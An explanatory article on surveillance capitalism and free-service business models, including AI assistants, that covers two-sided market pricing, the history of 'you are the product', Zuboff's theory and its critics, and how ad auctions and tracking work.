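# Surveillance capitalism and AI business models: does a free service make your data the product?

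## How can a service be free, and where does "you are the product" come from?

Many of the most widely used internet services can be used for free, although they cost a great deal to build and run. Examples include Google Search, Facebook and AI assistants (conversational AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI). Critics say that if you are not paying, you are the product. On this view, the company's real customers are advertisers, and it sells them its users, or data about its users.

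Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, rejects the saying but has a larger theory about the same businesses, called surveillance capitalism. It describes an economy in which companies take human experience as free raw material for predictions, which they sell to other businesses. Both the saying and the theory took shape around search engines and social networks, and they fit AI assistants less neatly. Some assistants carry advertising, while others charge a subscription and may still keep what their users type, or learn from it.

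### Who pays when the user does not

A service can be free to its users because advertisers pay for it. Google's search engine is the standard example. People search for free, and businesses pay to appear beside the results.

Paying users can also fund a service for people who use it free. Cloudflare sells security and content delivery services to website owners, and it provides them free to Have I Been Pwned, a site where people check whether their accounts have appeared in a data breach. Troy Hunt, who runs the site, writes in *If you're not paying for the product* that the arrangement "certainly doesn't make me a product".

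Investors sometimes fund a free service, covering its losses for some years in the hope of profits later. Twitter, for example, opened in 2006 and began selling promoted posts only in 2010. The web designer Derek Powazek was thinking of companies at this stage when he proposed replacing "you are the product" with "If you don't know how a startup will make money, neither do they." A member of the discussion site MetaFilter quoted his version in *A kind of supernatural resonance online* (2012).

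Wikipedia runs mostly on donations and carries no advertising. Apple gives maps and messaging to people who buy its phones, and recovers the cost in the price of the phone. Many companies combine these methods. YouTube, for example, shows advertisements to most viewers and sells the rest a subscription.

### Two-sided markets

Economists call a business a two-sided market when it serves two groups who need each other, such as users and advertisers, and sets a separate price for each. Newspapers worked this way long before the internet. Each extra reader raises what advertisers will pay, so a publisher can make money overall while selling the paper at a loss. The Canadian media scholar Dallas Smythe (1977), in *Communications*, observed that newspapers and magazines charged readers enough to cover delivery but not production.

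A small example shows when the price falls all the way to zero. Suppose a firm charges each user p dollars a month. It earns a dollars a month from advertisers for each user, and each user costs it c dollars a month to serve. The share of possible users who sign up is D(p) = 1 − p/10, so everyone joins at a price of zero, half of them join at $5, and nobody joins at $10. The firm's profit per possible user is then:

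(p + a − c) · (1 − p/10)

Raising the price slightly brings in more from everyone who stays, but it also drives some people away, and the firm loses p + a − c on each of them, including advertising revenue. The best price balances the gain and the loss, so 1 − p/10 = (p + a − c)/10, which gives p = (10 + c − a)/2. If this is negative, the firm charges nothing, because paying people to join would attract many who wanted only the payment.

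| Cost per user (c) | Advertising revenue per user (a) | Best price (p) | Users per 100 possible users | Profit per 100 possible users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $12 | $0 | 100 | $1,100 |
| $6 | $0 | $8.00 | 20 | $40 |
| $6 | $3 | $6.50 | 35 | $122.50 |
| $6 | $16 | $0 | 100 | $1,000 |

For the cheap service in the top row, the formula gives a price of −$0.50, so the firm earns more by offering it free than by charging for it. If it charged a dollar, ten in every hundred people would leave and its profit would drop from $1,100 to $1,080.

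The service that costs $6 per user and earns $3 from advertising has a most profitable price of $6.50. If the firm gave it away, it would lose $3 a month on every user. Advertising still lowers what users pay, since the price would be $8 without it. In this example, every dollar of advertising revenue lowers the price by fifty cents until the price reaches zero.

The service can be free only if a is at least 10 + c, meaning that advertising must cover the cost of serving a user plus the $10 that the keenest user would have paid. A service that is expensive to run can therefore carry advertising and still charge users, and it may never earn enough from advertising alone to be free.

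This matters for AI assistants because every answer uses computing time, so *c* is higher than it is for a stored web page, and it rises the more a person uses the assistant. The company pays to train the model once, however many people sign up, so that cost affects whether the business survives but not the best price. A company with a high *c* can charge users, lower *c* for people who do not pay by giving them a smaller model or fewer messages, let investors cover the loss for a time, or try to raise *a*.

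The example assumes that advertisements put nobody off, that every user is worth the same to advertisers, and that the firm sets one price for everyone. Real companies often offer both a free version and a paid one. But c and a still work against each other in these more complicated cases, which explains why a company with costly users cares so much about what advertisers will pay for them.

### Advertising, usage data and training

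Advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy. Contextual advertising identifies them by what they are reading or asking at that moment, so a page about tents carries an advertisement for tents. Behavioural advertising uses a record of what a person has done before, so someone who looked at tents last week sees an advertisement for tents on a page about tax.

Writing in Slate in 2018, Will Oremus compared two ways of advertising to football fans. A television station in Houston can show an advertisement to everyone watching *Monday Night Football*, while Facebook can show it to men in Houston aged 25 to 54 whose browsing suggests that they like football. Oremus thought the results would be roughly similar, though he gave no figures. Unlike the station, Facebook needs a file on each of those men to do this.

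Such files draw on usage data, meaning whatever a service records when someone uses it: conversations, files, ratings, clicks, device and location. A service would collect some of this even without advertisers. An AI assistant, for example, cannot continue yesterday's conversation unless the company has stored it. But conversations are unusually revealing, and an assistant can put what it has stored into plain words. In June 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on the Schneier on Security blog about an AI product that could write a profile of its own user, and called the result "an extraordinary amount of information, organized in human understandable ways".

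Companies that make AI assistants can also use people's conversations to train later versions of the model. This doesn't require an advertiser, because the company itself wants the data, and it may want a paying subscriber's conversations as much as a free user's.

### From television to personal data

The idea that a broadcaster sells its audience is much older than the web. Smythe hinted at it in a 1951 essay. The earliest well-known precursor of today's wording is in *Television Delivers People* (1973), a six-minute video by the artists Richard Serra and Carlota Fay Schoolman. White sentences scroll over a blue background while muzak plays. One reads "You are the product of t.v.," and another names the advertiser as the customer. According to MoMA's label for the video, Serra and Schoolman bought airtime in Chicago and in Amarillo, Texas, to broadcast it. Serra took the sentences from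 television conferences, according to EAI's catalogue entry, so some of the wording was probably the industry's own.

The artists Serra and Schoolman objected to corporate control over what goes on the air. They argued that popular entertainment is "basically propaganda for the status quo" because corporations own and control the networks, and that viewers get three-quarters of their news from television and form their judgements from it. Personal data is not part of their argument. They also rejected the idea that television was free, since viewers spent forty dollars on equipment to receive a message for every dollar the industry spent on equipment to send it.

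Smythe supplied the theory four years later. Marxist writers had mostly treated the mass media as a source of ideology, and Smythe wanted to know what the media actually sold. The answer was what he called the audience commodity. Advertisers buy "the services of audiences with predictable specifications", people who will pay attention in known numbers at known times. The programmes are a "free lunch", like the food that saloons once put out to bring in drinkers. Members of the audience even do a kind of unpaid work, because they learn which brands to buy. And they bear most of the expense: in Canada in 1975, by Smythe's account, audiences bore about three times as much of the cost as broadcasters and cable companies together. (That is far below the film's forty to one, but the film compares equipment only.)

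Data plays a part in Smythe's account. Advertisers ordered audiences by age, sex, income, home ownership and even credit card status, and research companies such as A.C. Nielsen checked that advertisers got what they had paid for. But these specifications described a crowd, so a network could promise a certain number of well-off homeowners at eight o'clock without keeping a file on each of them. Smythe was bothered that advertisers had a claim on people's free time and were shaping their wants, and Serra and Schoolman had a similar concern. Oremus concludes that the film's message was about culture and politics and had nothing to do with data privacy, and the text of the film supports that conclusion.

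By 1999, personal data had become central to the criticism. In *When you're the merchandise, not the customer*, Kevin Marks (2012) looked for the origin of the saying and found an article from that year by Claire Wolfe, "Little brother is watching you". Wolfe repeatedly asked who the customer was. It was no longer the reader, whose life had become "someone else's salable, searchable, investigatable data". Wolfe's target seems to have been corporate America in general, and the passages Marks quotes contain no criticism of free services as such.

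Marks found other versions that came before the modern one. In 2004 a member of a programmers' forum, discussing Google's new email service, called its users the commodity and explained that Google made them more attractive to advertisers by showing each advertisement only to people in its target group. In 2006 somebody on another forum wrote of Google that "you're not the customer, you're the product", and compared it with broadcast television. Philip Broughton's 2008 book about Harvard Business School has an anecdote about an MBA student, on a course that costs a great deal, who complains of being treated badly for a customer and is told by an administrator that the student is the product.

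The version that spread came from Andrew Lewis, whom the blog Conversable Economist identifies as the MetaFilter member blue_beetle. On 26 August 2010, Lewis wrote, "If you are not paying for it, you're not the customer ..." *If you're not paying for it, you are the product*, a history of the phrase, puts the comment at 1:41 p.m., three minutes after the discussion opened.

Its subject was Digg, a site where users voted news stories up or down, and which had just introduced an unpopular redesign. In the opening post, *User-driven discontent* (2010), a member called Rhaomi complained that Digg now favoured large publishers over its own users and had made it hard to see how stories reached the front page. Rhaomi did not complain about misuse of data. So the famous sentence about personal data began as a remark about who controls what people see, as did the earlier complaint about television.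 In *Tim Cook quotes Blue Beetle* (2014), a later MetaFilter discussion, another member quotes Lewis as taking credit only for "putting the words in that order at that time", and Lewis adds there that "technically it was about Digg".

Schneier tied the words firmly to privacy, and he had started before Lewis. *Bruce Schneier on privacy, security, control, and google* (2010), a set of notes on his talk at a security summit, records him describing users as the product Google sells to its customers. His own listing of the talk, *Individual Security and Privacy* (2010), dates it to 4 May, almost four months before Lewis's comment on MetaFilter. He made the same charge against Facebook in a talk at the RSA security conference in London, which ITWeb's *Social networks herald death of privacy* (2010) dates to 12 October. According to Silicon UK's *RSA* report, he reasoned that social networks gather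 information and store it for their own purposes. Time's *Facebook* post brought the line to general readers, along with his accusation that such sites were "deliberately killing privacy" for profit.

The saying then spread quickly, usually in its privacy sense. A columnist quoted Lewis in *The Independent* in May 2011, and a *Forbes* writer used the line in March 2012 to remind readers that Google was watching. In 2014 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, used it to set Apple apart from free online services, a contrast that served Apple's interests because it makes most of its money from devices. When news broke in March 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, the CNN presenter Jake Tapper posted Schneier's line about Facebook, more than seven years after it first appeared.

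## What does the theory of surveillance capitalism claim?

Zuboff built the theory from the history of Google. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she compares Google's role to that of Ford and General Motors in the history of mass production. People at Google found a new way of making money by trial and error, and other companies learned it from them. She argues that the method has since spread from Silicon Valley to every sector of the economy.

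### From search logs to predictions

From the start, Google recorded what people did when they searched. The logs held search terms, clicks, locations and time spent on a page, according to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*. At first the company treated the logs as waste and stored them carelessly, but it later realized it could use them to improve the search engine. For instance, if thousands of people type a misspelled word and correct it a moment later, the logs contain most of the data required to build a spelling checker.

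Zuboff calls this the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle". Google used people's data only to improve the service for them, so the value they created by searching came back to them as better search. She approves of this stage. Users were still "ends-in-themselves", she writes, and Google had nothing left over to sell.

In 2001, after the dot-com crash, investors wanted profits. Google already sold advertisements, but advertisers chose which search terms to appear beside. This contextual advertising needed no record of the person searching. Google now began using its logs to show people advertisements they were more likely to click. Accounts of the theory date the change slightly differently. In *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), a long review of the book, Yale law professor Amy Kapczynski dates it to 2002. The Nation cites a patent application that Google filed in 2003, titled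 "Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising".

Zuboff calls the data that Google used in this way behavioural surplus, meaning data about users beyond what a company needs to improve its service. She compares the surplus to raw material and machine learning to a factory that turns it into prediction products. These are calculations of what people will do, such as how likely they are to click an advertisement.

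A simplified auction shows why such a calculation is worth money. Suppose someone searches for boots. One shop offers Google $1 for every click on its advertisement, and another offers $2. Among everybody who searches for boots, 4 in 100 click on the first shop's advertisement and 1.5 in 100 click on the second's. With only the search term to go on, Google shows the first advertisement, because it earns 4 cents on average by showing that one and 3 cents by showing the second. But Google also has a record of this person, which neither shop has seen, and it suggests a taste for expensive boots. Google therefore puts the chance of a click at 1 in 100 for the first shop and 5 in 100 for the second, which makes showing the second advertisement worth 10 cents on average and showing the first worth 1 cent.

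The winning shop has not seen the prediction either. It bought a click, and Google used the prediction to choose which shop's ad to show. Zuboff's statement that Google sells predictions is therefore a little loose, at least for advertising, though the prediction did raise the takings from 1 cent to 10 cents.

She calls the markets where companies trade on such calculations behavioural futures markets, because the buyers are in effect betting on what people will do. Advertisers were the first customers, but she sees no reason why they should be the only ones. In the book's chapter *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* she writes that the new systems are "only incidentally about ads", just as Ford's production system was only incidentally about cars. An insurer might pay to know how somebody drives, and a plumbing firm might pay to know whose boiler is about to fail.

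Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, the year it first sold shares to the public. Zuboff credits behavioural surplus for the rise. The figures fit her account but cannot establish it on their own, because Google made other changes in those years. Zuboff herself quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who credited his own moment of insight to the economist Hal Varian's work on advertising auctions: "All of a sudden, we realized we were in the auction business." An auction can raise the price of an advertisement even when the seller knows nothing about the searcher except the words in the search box.

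Zuboff uses the word surveillance because Google did all this without asking people and, she argues, took care that they would not notice. She draws on the memoir of Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive, who recalled that co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot" and endanger data collection. Page even had doubts about a screen in the reception lobby that showed visitors live search queries. In Zuboff's view, the right to decide what to reveal has passed from many individuals to a few companies, which keep their own affairs very private. She therefore thinks it is wrong to say that privacy is simply disappearing.

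### The pressure to collect more, and then to steer

Companies that sell predictions compete on accuracy, and more data generally makes predictions more accurate. This puts companies under pressure to gather behavioural surplus on the largest scale they can, which Zuboff calls the extraction imperative.

Companies eventually need more varied data as well as more of it. A record of someone's searches shows little about how they sleep or drive, so companies look for data away from the screen. Amazon opened its voice assistant Alexa to the makers of lights and dishwashers, agreed to put its speakers in nearly 5,000 hotel rooms in Las Vegas, and by 2018 had deals with builders to install them in the ceilings of new houses. The book's examples include smart vodka bottles and internet-enabled rectal thermometers. Companies also look for deeper data, such as tone of voice or facial expression, from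 which software might infer a mood. Zuboff groups all of this under the prediction imperative.

The last step alarms Zuboff most. She argues that the surest way to predict what people will do is to make them do it. "It is no longer enough to automate information flows about us," she writes; "the goal now is to automate us." In the boots example, Google can earn more either by guessing better who will click or by making a click more likely. Zuboff grants that advertisers have always tried to influence people, but she thinks it is new for a system to watch each person continuously, adjust what they see, and check at once whether the adjustment worked.

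Zuboff cites several cases as evidence. Facebook altered what people saw in their feeds and reported that emotions could spread between users without their awareness. Pokémon Go, a phone game that began inside Google, placed its virtual creatures so that players walked to shops and restaurants that had paid for the visits. A lender or insurer can switch off a car's engine when a payment is late. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that even if his system changed the behaviour of only five per cent of people, those people had done something they otherwise would not have.

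These cases all show that a company can now act on large numbers of people remotely and cheaply, but they do not show that it can reliably get people to do what it wants. Switching off an engine is a direct form of control, but it enforces a debt and requires no prediction. Pokémon Go got people to go to particular places, but they had chosen to play a game that consisted of walking to places, and they could still leave the restaurant without ordering. The data scientist was describing his own system and had good reason to think well of it.

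Zuboff calls this capacity instrumentarian power and distinguishes it from totalitarianism. Totalitarian governments used violence and wanted to possess people's souls, whereas the companies she describes do not care what people believe, as long as people behave in ways the companies can measure and sell.

### Why users are not the product

Zuboff rejects the saying "you are the product", although her theory sounds like a longer version of it. She describes users as the source of the raw material, "neither buyers nor sellers nor products". In *All-seeing glass eye*, an excerpt from her book, she writes, "You are not the product; you are the abandoned carcass", comparing users to elephants killed for their ivory.

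The difference goes back to a question from early in her research. In 2012 she heard Schmidt say in a speech that Google does not sell its users' data, and she phoned data scientists she knew to ask how he could say that in public. She concluded that the statement was true, because Google keeps the data and sells what it makes from it. "Why would they sell the raw material?" she asks in The Intercept's *A Fundamentally Illegitimate Choice*, a 2019 interview. "Without the raw material, they've got nothing." She adds that a company can let users see the data they supplied without letting them see what it has inferred from that data.

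The distinction matters for policy. Someone who takes the saying literally might support a law against selling personal data, but if Zuboff is right, Google could obey that law and carry on almost as before.

The saying also links the problem to free services, but Zuboff finds the same problem in products that people buy. The Nest thermostat, which Google's parent company owns, senses when people are at home and learns their habits. Two University of London scholars worked out that a buyer who joined the whole system of connected devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts.

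Zuboff also rejects the view of Google as a two-sided market, in which users and advertisers are both customers and users pay a price of zero. She sees only one market transaction, the sale to advertisers. She argues that Google's relationship with its users lies outside any market, because Google never made them an offer they could consider and refuse. It took the by-product of their searches and turned it into something it could sell.

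Zuboff thinks the loss of a real exchange between companies and the public has political consequences. Industrial companies needed ordinary people as workers and customers, which gave the public some power over them. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, when its stock market value was $225 billion. Google was worth $532 billion at the end of 2016 and had never employed more than 75,000 people. In her view, Google did not need the public as customers either, since its revenue came from advertisers.

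A review in The New Atlantis disputes the first part of this. The reviewer argues that people who use Google get a reliable search engine in exchange for their data, so both sides gain. Every profit-seeking company treats its customers partly as a means to revenue, and customers treat companies as a means too.

Zuboff's objection doesn't refute the economists' model, which only predicts when a company will charge nothing. That prediction holds whether or not users understand the terms. The model also shows that Google depends on the public, since it loses advertising revenue if users leave. Zuboff underrates this dependence. But the model usually takes advertising revenue per user as given, while Zuboff asks how Google raised it and whether anybody agreed to that.

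### An older theory with the same name

Others besides Zuboff used the term. In the summer of 2014, the socialist magazine Monthly Review published *Surveillance Capitalism*, an article by John Bellamy Foster, a sociologist who edited the magazine, and the media scholar Robert McChesney. Their account starts at the end of the Second World War, more than fifty years before Google sold its first advertisement.

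After the war, American factories could produce far more than people seemed likely to buy, and officials feared a return of the Depression. "You don't have a problem of production," Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a congressional committee in 1944. "The important thing is markets." Foster and McChesney argue that permanent military spending and marketing absorbed the excess, joined by the growth of finance after the crisis of the 1970s. American spending on advertising rose from $3 billion in 1929 to $12 billion in 1962. All three required watching people, as possible subversives, shoppers or borrowers, and all three helped pay for the computers and networks that made watching easier.

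Foster and McChesney use "surplus" to mean the wealth that an economy produces beyond what it can readily absorb, while Zuboff uses it to mean data. They examine the Pentagon and the advertising industry side by side from the 1950s onwards, whereas she focuses on a change of business model at one company and treats the state mainly as an accomplice that failed to regulate.

Monthly Review's *June 2018 (Volume 70, Number 2)* (2018) claims that the magazine coined the term "surveillance capitalism", and complains that Zuboff took it up in 2015 without attribution and separated it from class and the military. The complaint about attribution looks weak, since the critic Evgeny Morozov dates her first use to 2014, the same year as the magazine's. The complaint about scope is harder to dismiss, because much of what Zuboff describes, including the systematic study of customers, existed long before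 Google began studying its search logs.

### Can data be left over?

Rob Lucas, reviewing Zuboff's book in New Left Review, criticizes the theory's central concept, the surplus. Zuboff writes that good search results "used up" the value of user data until Google found a surplus. But data isn't used up, because a company can use the same record a thousand times and still have it. If the service never finishes consuming its share, there is no remainder to call a surplus, and no line between the harmless reinvestment cycle and the skimming of that surplus.

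Google can use a click on the third search result both to judge whether that result should rank higher and to infer what the person may buy. Lucas thinks the question of whether this click is behavioural surplus has no answer, because Zuboff describes two uses of data as if they were two quantities of it. He argues that defining surplus as any data a company uses commercially does not help either, because Zuboff also finds behavioural surplus in China's social credit system, whose purpose is social control, not sales.

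Zuboff's definition partly resolves this difficulty, since it refers to what a service requires. One can ask what data a company would collect, and how long it would keep it, if it had no advertisers. A thermostat has to sense whether anyone is at home to save heat, but it does not have to pass that information to other companies for analysis, which Zuboff says Nest's terms allowed. This test separates some practices from others, but the data in the example is the same in both cases and only its use differs, which is Lucas's point. Behavioural surplus makes sense as a name for a use of data that serves someone other than the user, but not as a measurable stock, so claims that companies compete to accumulate it should not be taken as economics in the strict sense.

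A related objection is that collecting data about people is not theft. Zuboff writes of dispossession and of an "original sin of simple robbery", but Lucas answers that if someone spies on him and takes notes, his behaviour is still his. The reviewer in The New Atlantis, writing from the opposite political direction, likewise argues that a family that posts a video of its holiday in Rome still has the video and the memories after Facebook has used it to choose an advertisement for a trattoria.

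Both are right about property, but Zuboff's better argument is mostly about who gets to decide. If a stranger reads someone's diary and puts it back, the owner still has the diary, but most people would say the stranger has taken away the owner's right to decide who reads it. The stranger has wronged the owner, but "robbery" is not the right word for it. The value of the data also matters less in this argument.

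### Is it a new kind of capitalism?

Zuboff claims that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism. Lucas doubts this because Google and Facebook earned almost all their revenue from advertising when he wrote. Other companies pay for that advertising out of their own revenue, so it is a cost for the economy as a whole. An industry that depends on other companies' marketing budgets can grow very rich, but it can hardly drive those companies.

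Lucas also thinks that an advertising company has good reason to improve its predictions only up to a point, beyond which it would be wasting money. Suppose a person has $100 left to spend this month, and three shops each want all of it. A platform could not guarantee the sale to all three, however much it knew. If it guaranteed the sale to one, the other two would have no reason to advertise. It does better when its predictions are just accurate enough for several shops to think they have a chance. This argument counts against Zuboff's picture of companies driven towards total certainty, but it counts less against her worry about insurers or employers, who do not share a customer's attention with rivals and might want all the certainty they can get.

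Morozov attacked the claim of dominance at greater length in *Capitalism's new clothes*, published in *The Baffler* in 2019. According to a detailed Spanish summary (cristobalrn, 2021), he finds three theses mixed together in Zuboff's book. The modest one describes how companies such as Google and Facebook fight over data, at the expense of people's autonomy. The ambitious one is that the hunt for data now drives a new economic order. The circular one is that surveillance capitalists do what they do because surveillance capitalism requires it. Morozov thinks Zuboff asserts the ambitious thesis and relies on the circular one whenever she needs to support it.

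Morozov has a simpler explanation. Technology companies, like other companies, want long-term profits, and they collect data when that helps. Amazon uses what it learns from its Kindle readers both to suggest books and to show advertisements, so it belongs to both the good regime and the bad one, unless one accepts that it is just trying to sell more. Uber does not rely on advertising. It lost billions of dollars a year while investors kept funding it, and Morozov thinks they were funding the defeat of its rivals, with data as one tool among several. He also made a point that has held up well: a theory based on profit would still apply if companies moved their main business from targeted advertising to cloud computing or artificial intelligence.

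This criticism can be partly answered. Zuboff does not deny that companies seek profit, and she says explicitly that the older laws of capitalism still hold. The profit motive explains why Google's investors were impatient in 2001, but not why the company satisfied them by predicting clicks rather than, for example, charging for searches. Zuboff tries to explain that choice in her history. But this defence gives up the ambitious thesis, because it implies that the pressure to collect data is strong only in businesses that make their money from predictions. Kapczynski reaches much the same conclusion. She finds the account of the largest internet firms perceptive, but says that Zuboff asserts the larger claim without defending it.

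Both critics also object to Zuboff's preferred alternative, a capitalism that uses data only to serve its customers, with Apple and its iPod as the early model. According to cristobalrn's summary, Morozov points out that this alternative also collects data, so Zuboff must be objecting to the manipulation that follows rather than to surveillance or capitalism. Kapczynski notes that the book mentions Apple's tax avoidance and treatment of workers only in passing. A theory that sorts companies by how they use people's data explains little about how Amazon treats its warehouse workers.

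### Mind control or monopoly?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, published *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, a short book replying to Zuboff, in August 2020. He shares her alarm but thinks she has mistaken the source of the companies' power. In his summary of her view, machine learning lets companies shape behaviour so well that people can no longer reward good firms and punish bad ones, and ordinary remedies such as breaking up companies no longer work. He does not believe anyone used data to build "a mind-control ray to sell us fidget spinners", and says Zuboff takes the companies' boasts too seriously.

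The few existing experiments tend to support his view. Kapczynski cites a study of advertisements matched to people's personalities, in which targeting about 7,700 people produced one additional purchase, and other researchers have argued that even this estimate may be too high. Such a small effect can still be profitable when advertisements are cheap, but it is far from control over people's behavior. Kapczynski adds that it would be "foolish to dismiss" the concern, because the studies are few and the techniques will improve.

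When an interviewer for The Intercept told Zuboff that Facebook's and Twitter's lists of his interests were comically wrong, she answered that accuracy was "almost secondary" because the companies had no right to intervene in his life. That is a fair moral position, since someone who tries to manipulate people and fails has still done something objectionable. But it doesn't support the rest of her theory, because companies have instrumentarian power only if their interventions work.

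Doctorow attributes the harm to monopoly. If people use only one search engine and it gives a wrong answer, they will believe it because they have nothing to compare it with. Once four or five companies run an industry, they can agree on what they want from governments and have the money to get it. The people qualified to regulate them also tend to be their former employees. Doctorow cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission under President Trump in 2020, a former lawyer for the telecommunications company Verizon. He also points to lock-in, which can cause harm even where advertising is not involved. His example is Apple, the company that Zuboff holds up as the alternative. Because Apple alone decides which programs run on an iPhone, the Chinese government had to order only one company to remove privacy apps from its citizens' phones.

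Zuboff objects that breaking up the companies would create ten surveillance capitalists where there are now two, according to cristobalrn's account of Morozov's review. The objection has force if all ten depended on the same kind of advertising, because they would compete, and she argues that competition drives companies to collect more data. But a break-up might also help privacy, since users who dislike one company's practices could move to another, though they would need to know what those practices were.

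The two explanations overlap more than the argument between them suggests. Zuboff says that users have no exit from these services partly because the alternatives have gone, which is a claim about monopoly. Doctorow calls surveillance capitalism "a real, serious, urgent problem" and fears that files compiled without people's consent will be used to silence opponents of those in power. Schneier (2020) wrote in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, "I think it's both," adding that surveillance capitalism has properties that make it especially unethical and that tolerating monopolies is also extremely damaging. The remedies still differ, since a privacy law could limit what Google records without reducing its dominance in search, while a break-up would give people somewhere else to go without changing what an advertising company wants to know about them.

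## What do advertisers buy, and how much does personal data add?

Advertisers pay for views, clicks or new customers. They buy most online advertising in automated auctions while a page loads. Personal data affects these auctions mainly by improving estimates of who will respond. The amount of money it adds is uncertain, and researchers' estimates of what websites would lose without tracking range from about 4% of their advertising revenue to around two-thirds.

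### One advertisement, from request to report

The simplest case is a social network that sells its own advertising. Suppose a shoe shop uploads an advertisement there, sets a daily budget, offers up to $2 per click, and perhaps asks to reach adults in one city. The network does not give the shop a list of those people.

When somebody opens the app, it requests an advertisement from the network's servers. The request identifies the person's account and device, and often gives a rough location. The network can also look up the account's past activity, but the shop sees none of this information.

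The network then estimates the chance that this person will click on each advertisement that could fill the space (Zuboff's prediction product). It multiplies that chance by the bid, as in the boots example. Suppose the shoe shop bids $2 a click and its predicted click rate is 1.8%, which gives it a score of 3.6 cents. A phone company bids $3 a click, but its predicted click rate is only 0.9%, so its score is 2.7 cents and the shoe shop wins. Neither company sees the other's bid or the predictions.

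In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest price that would still have kept it in first place. The shoe shop had to match a score of 2.7 cents, which at a click rate of 1.8% takes a bid of $1.50 ($1.50 × 0.018 = $0.027). The shop therefore pays $1.50 if the person clicks, and nothing otherwise. Real networks also adjust the score in other ways, for example by lowering it for advertisements that people tend to hide.

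Finally, the network sends the shop a report. It might show 10,000 views, 180 clicks and a bill for $270, but no names. The shop does learn something about the people who click, because it can record what they do on its website.

Shops also send data to the network. Many add a "pixel" to their websites, a piece of the network's code that tells the network when someone makes a purchase. According to *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2023), Meta uses this data to train a model that predicts who will buy, then shows the advertisement to people with a high predicted chance of buying. Google, TikTok, Snapchat and others offer similar tools. The network therefore learns which people bought shoes, but it tells the shop only how many people saw the advertisement.

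### When data raises the price, and when it lowers it

Better predictions do not always earn the network more money. Suppose only shoe sellers and tent sellers advertise, and each bids $2 a click. At first the network has no data about its users, so it predicts a 1% click rate for every advertisement. All the scores are equal, and the winner must pay its full bid to stay ahead of the runner-up. A thousand views bring ten clicks and earn the network $20.

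Then the network starts recording what its users click on. It finds that half of them click on shoe advertisements 1.8% of the time and on tent advertisements 0.2% of the time, while the other half do the reverse. It can now show each group the advertisements that group clicks on more, and a thousand views bring 18 clicks.

With two shoe sellers and two tent sellers, every winner still faces an equal rival and pays $2 a click, so revenue rises to $36 per thousand views. With one of each, the shoe seller's only rival for a shoe lover is the tent seller, whose score is $2 × 0.2%, or 0.4 cents. The shoe seller can match that score by paying about 22 cents a click, so revenue falls to $4 per thousand views, a fifth of what it was before the network had any data.

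| Sellers bidding | Does the network use data? | Clicks per 1,000 views | Average price per click | Network's revenue per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of each kind | No | 10 | $2.00 | $20 |
| Two shoe, two tent | Yes | 18 | $2.00 | $36 |
| Two shoe, one tent | Yes | 18 | $1.11 | $20 |
| One shoe, one tent | Yes | 18 | $0.22 | $4 |

The data is equally accurate in the last three rows. If a click is worth $2 to a seller, the data raises the value of a thousand views from $20 to $36 in all three, and competition between sellers determines who gets the increase. With two rival sellers of each kind, bidding gives the whole increase to the network. With only one seller of each kind, the seller pays $4 and keeps $32. With two shoe sellers and one tent seller, the network earns exactly what it earned without the data.

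Tracking lets advertisers target very narrow groups of users, and few advertisers may want any one group. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2024), in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, call such a group a thin market. An ad network can guard against low prices by setting a minimum, or by describing users more broadly, as "interested in the outdoors", so that shoe and tent sellers have to compete for them again. Many auctions for website ad space now charge the winner its own bid instead of the second-highest bid, but an advertiser who expects no serious rival will still bid low.

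The problem can also arise when one advertiser has data its rivals lack. If only one shop knows that somebody looked at tents yesterday, only that shop has a reason to bid high to advertise to that person today. Johnson, Jungbauer and Preuss modelled markets in which advertisers control tracking data in this way. They found that a system based on broad interest categories, which weakens that control, can show people more relevant advertisements and may also protect their privacy better.

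Thin markets are probably less of a problem for Google or Meta, which have millions of advertisers, than for a small website whose readers interest only a few companies.

### Selling data and selling access to people

The network in these examples sells access to people and keeps its data about them, so an advertiser who buys a click has to return to the network for the next one. A data broker sells the data itself, such as a list of phone identifiers with the places each phone has been. The buyer can copy the list, combine it with other lists and use it for years.

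Newspapers and other independent websites usually sell advertising in a way that combines the two. *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025), from the CMA, the British competition regulator, describes the chain of companies involved. The website passes its ad space to a sell-side company, which runs an auction. Buy-side companies bid on behalf of advertisers, using what they know about the person who will see the ad.

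Advertisers have mostly relied on third-party cookies to recognize people online. These are small files that a company other than the website's owner places in the visitor's browser. According to *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019), an exchange, the marketplace that runs the ad auctions, reads the same cookie on every site in its network. This lets it follow one browser from site to site and sort its user into an audience, such as car enthusiasts. When the next ad space comes up for sale, the exchange looks up the cookie and lets advertisers bid for that audience.

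Bidders in these auctions need some information about an ad space to value it, so the exchange sends each of them a request that may include the page address, the device, a location and an identifier for the person. Losing bidders receive this data too. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused a data broker, Mobilewalla, of collecting people's information from such auctions and keeping the data even when it had not won.

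Medeiros, Glatzl Junior and Lifschitz (2024), in *Surveillance Capitalism Revealed*, recorded a phone's traffic during a visit to Samsung's website. The phone also contacted Facebook, TikTok, Pinterest, the advertising company Criteo and the ad exchange AppNexus, among others. Samsung's advertisements then appeared on a Brazilian news site. The recording clearly shows that other companies received information about the visit. It is weaker evidence that the visit caused the advertisements, because Samsung advertises widely and the researchers describe no comparison with a phone that had never visited its site.

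A few companies receive much of this traffic. *An Empirical Inquiry into Surveillance Capitalism* (Bonfils, 2025) used browsing data that users of the privacy tool Ghostery agreed to share, and found Google's trackers on about 78% of page loads between 2017 and 2025 and Facebook's on 21%. These users are not typical, but the pages they visit contain trackers for other visitors too.

### What "we do not sell your data" means in California

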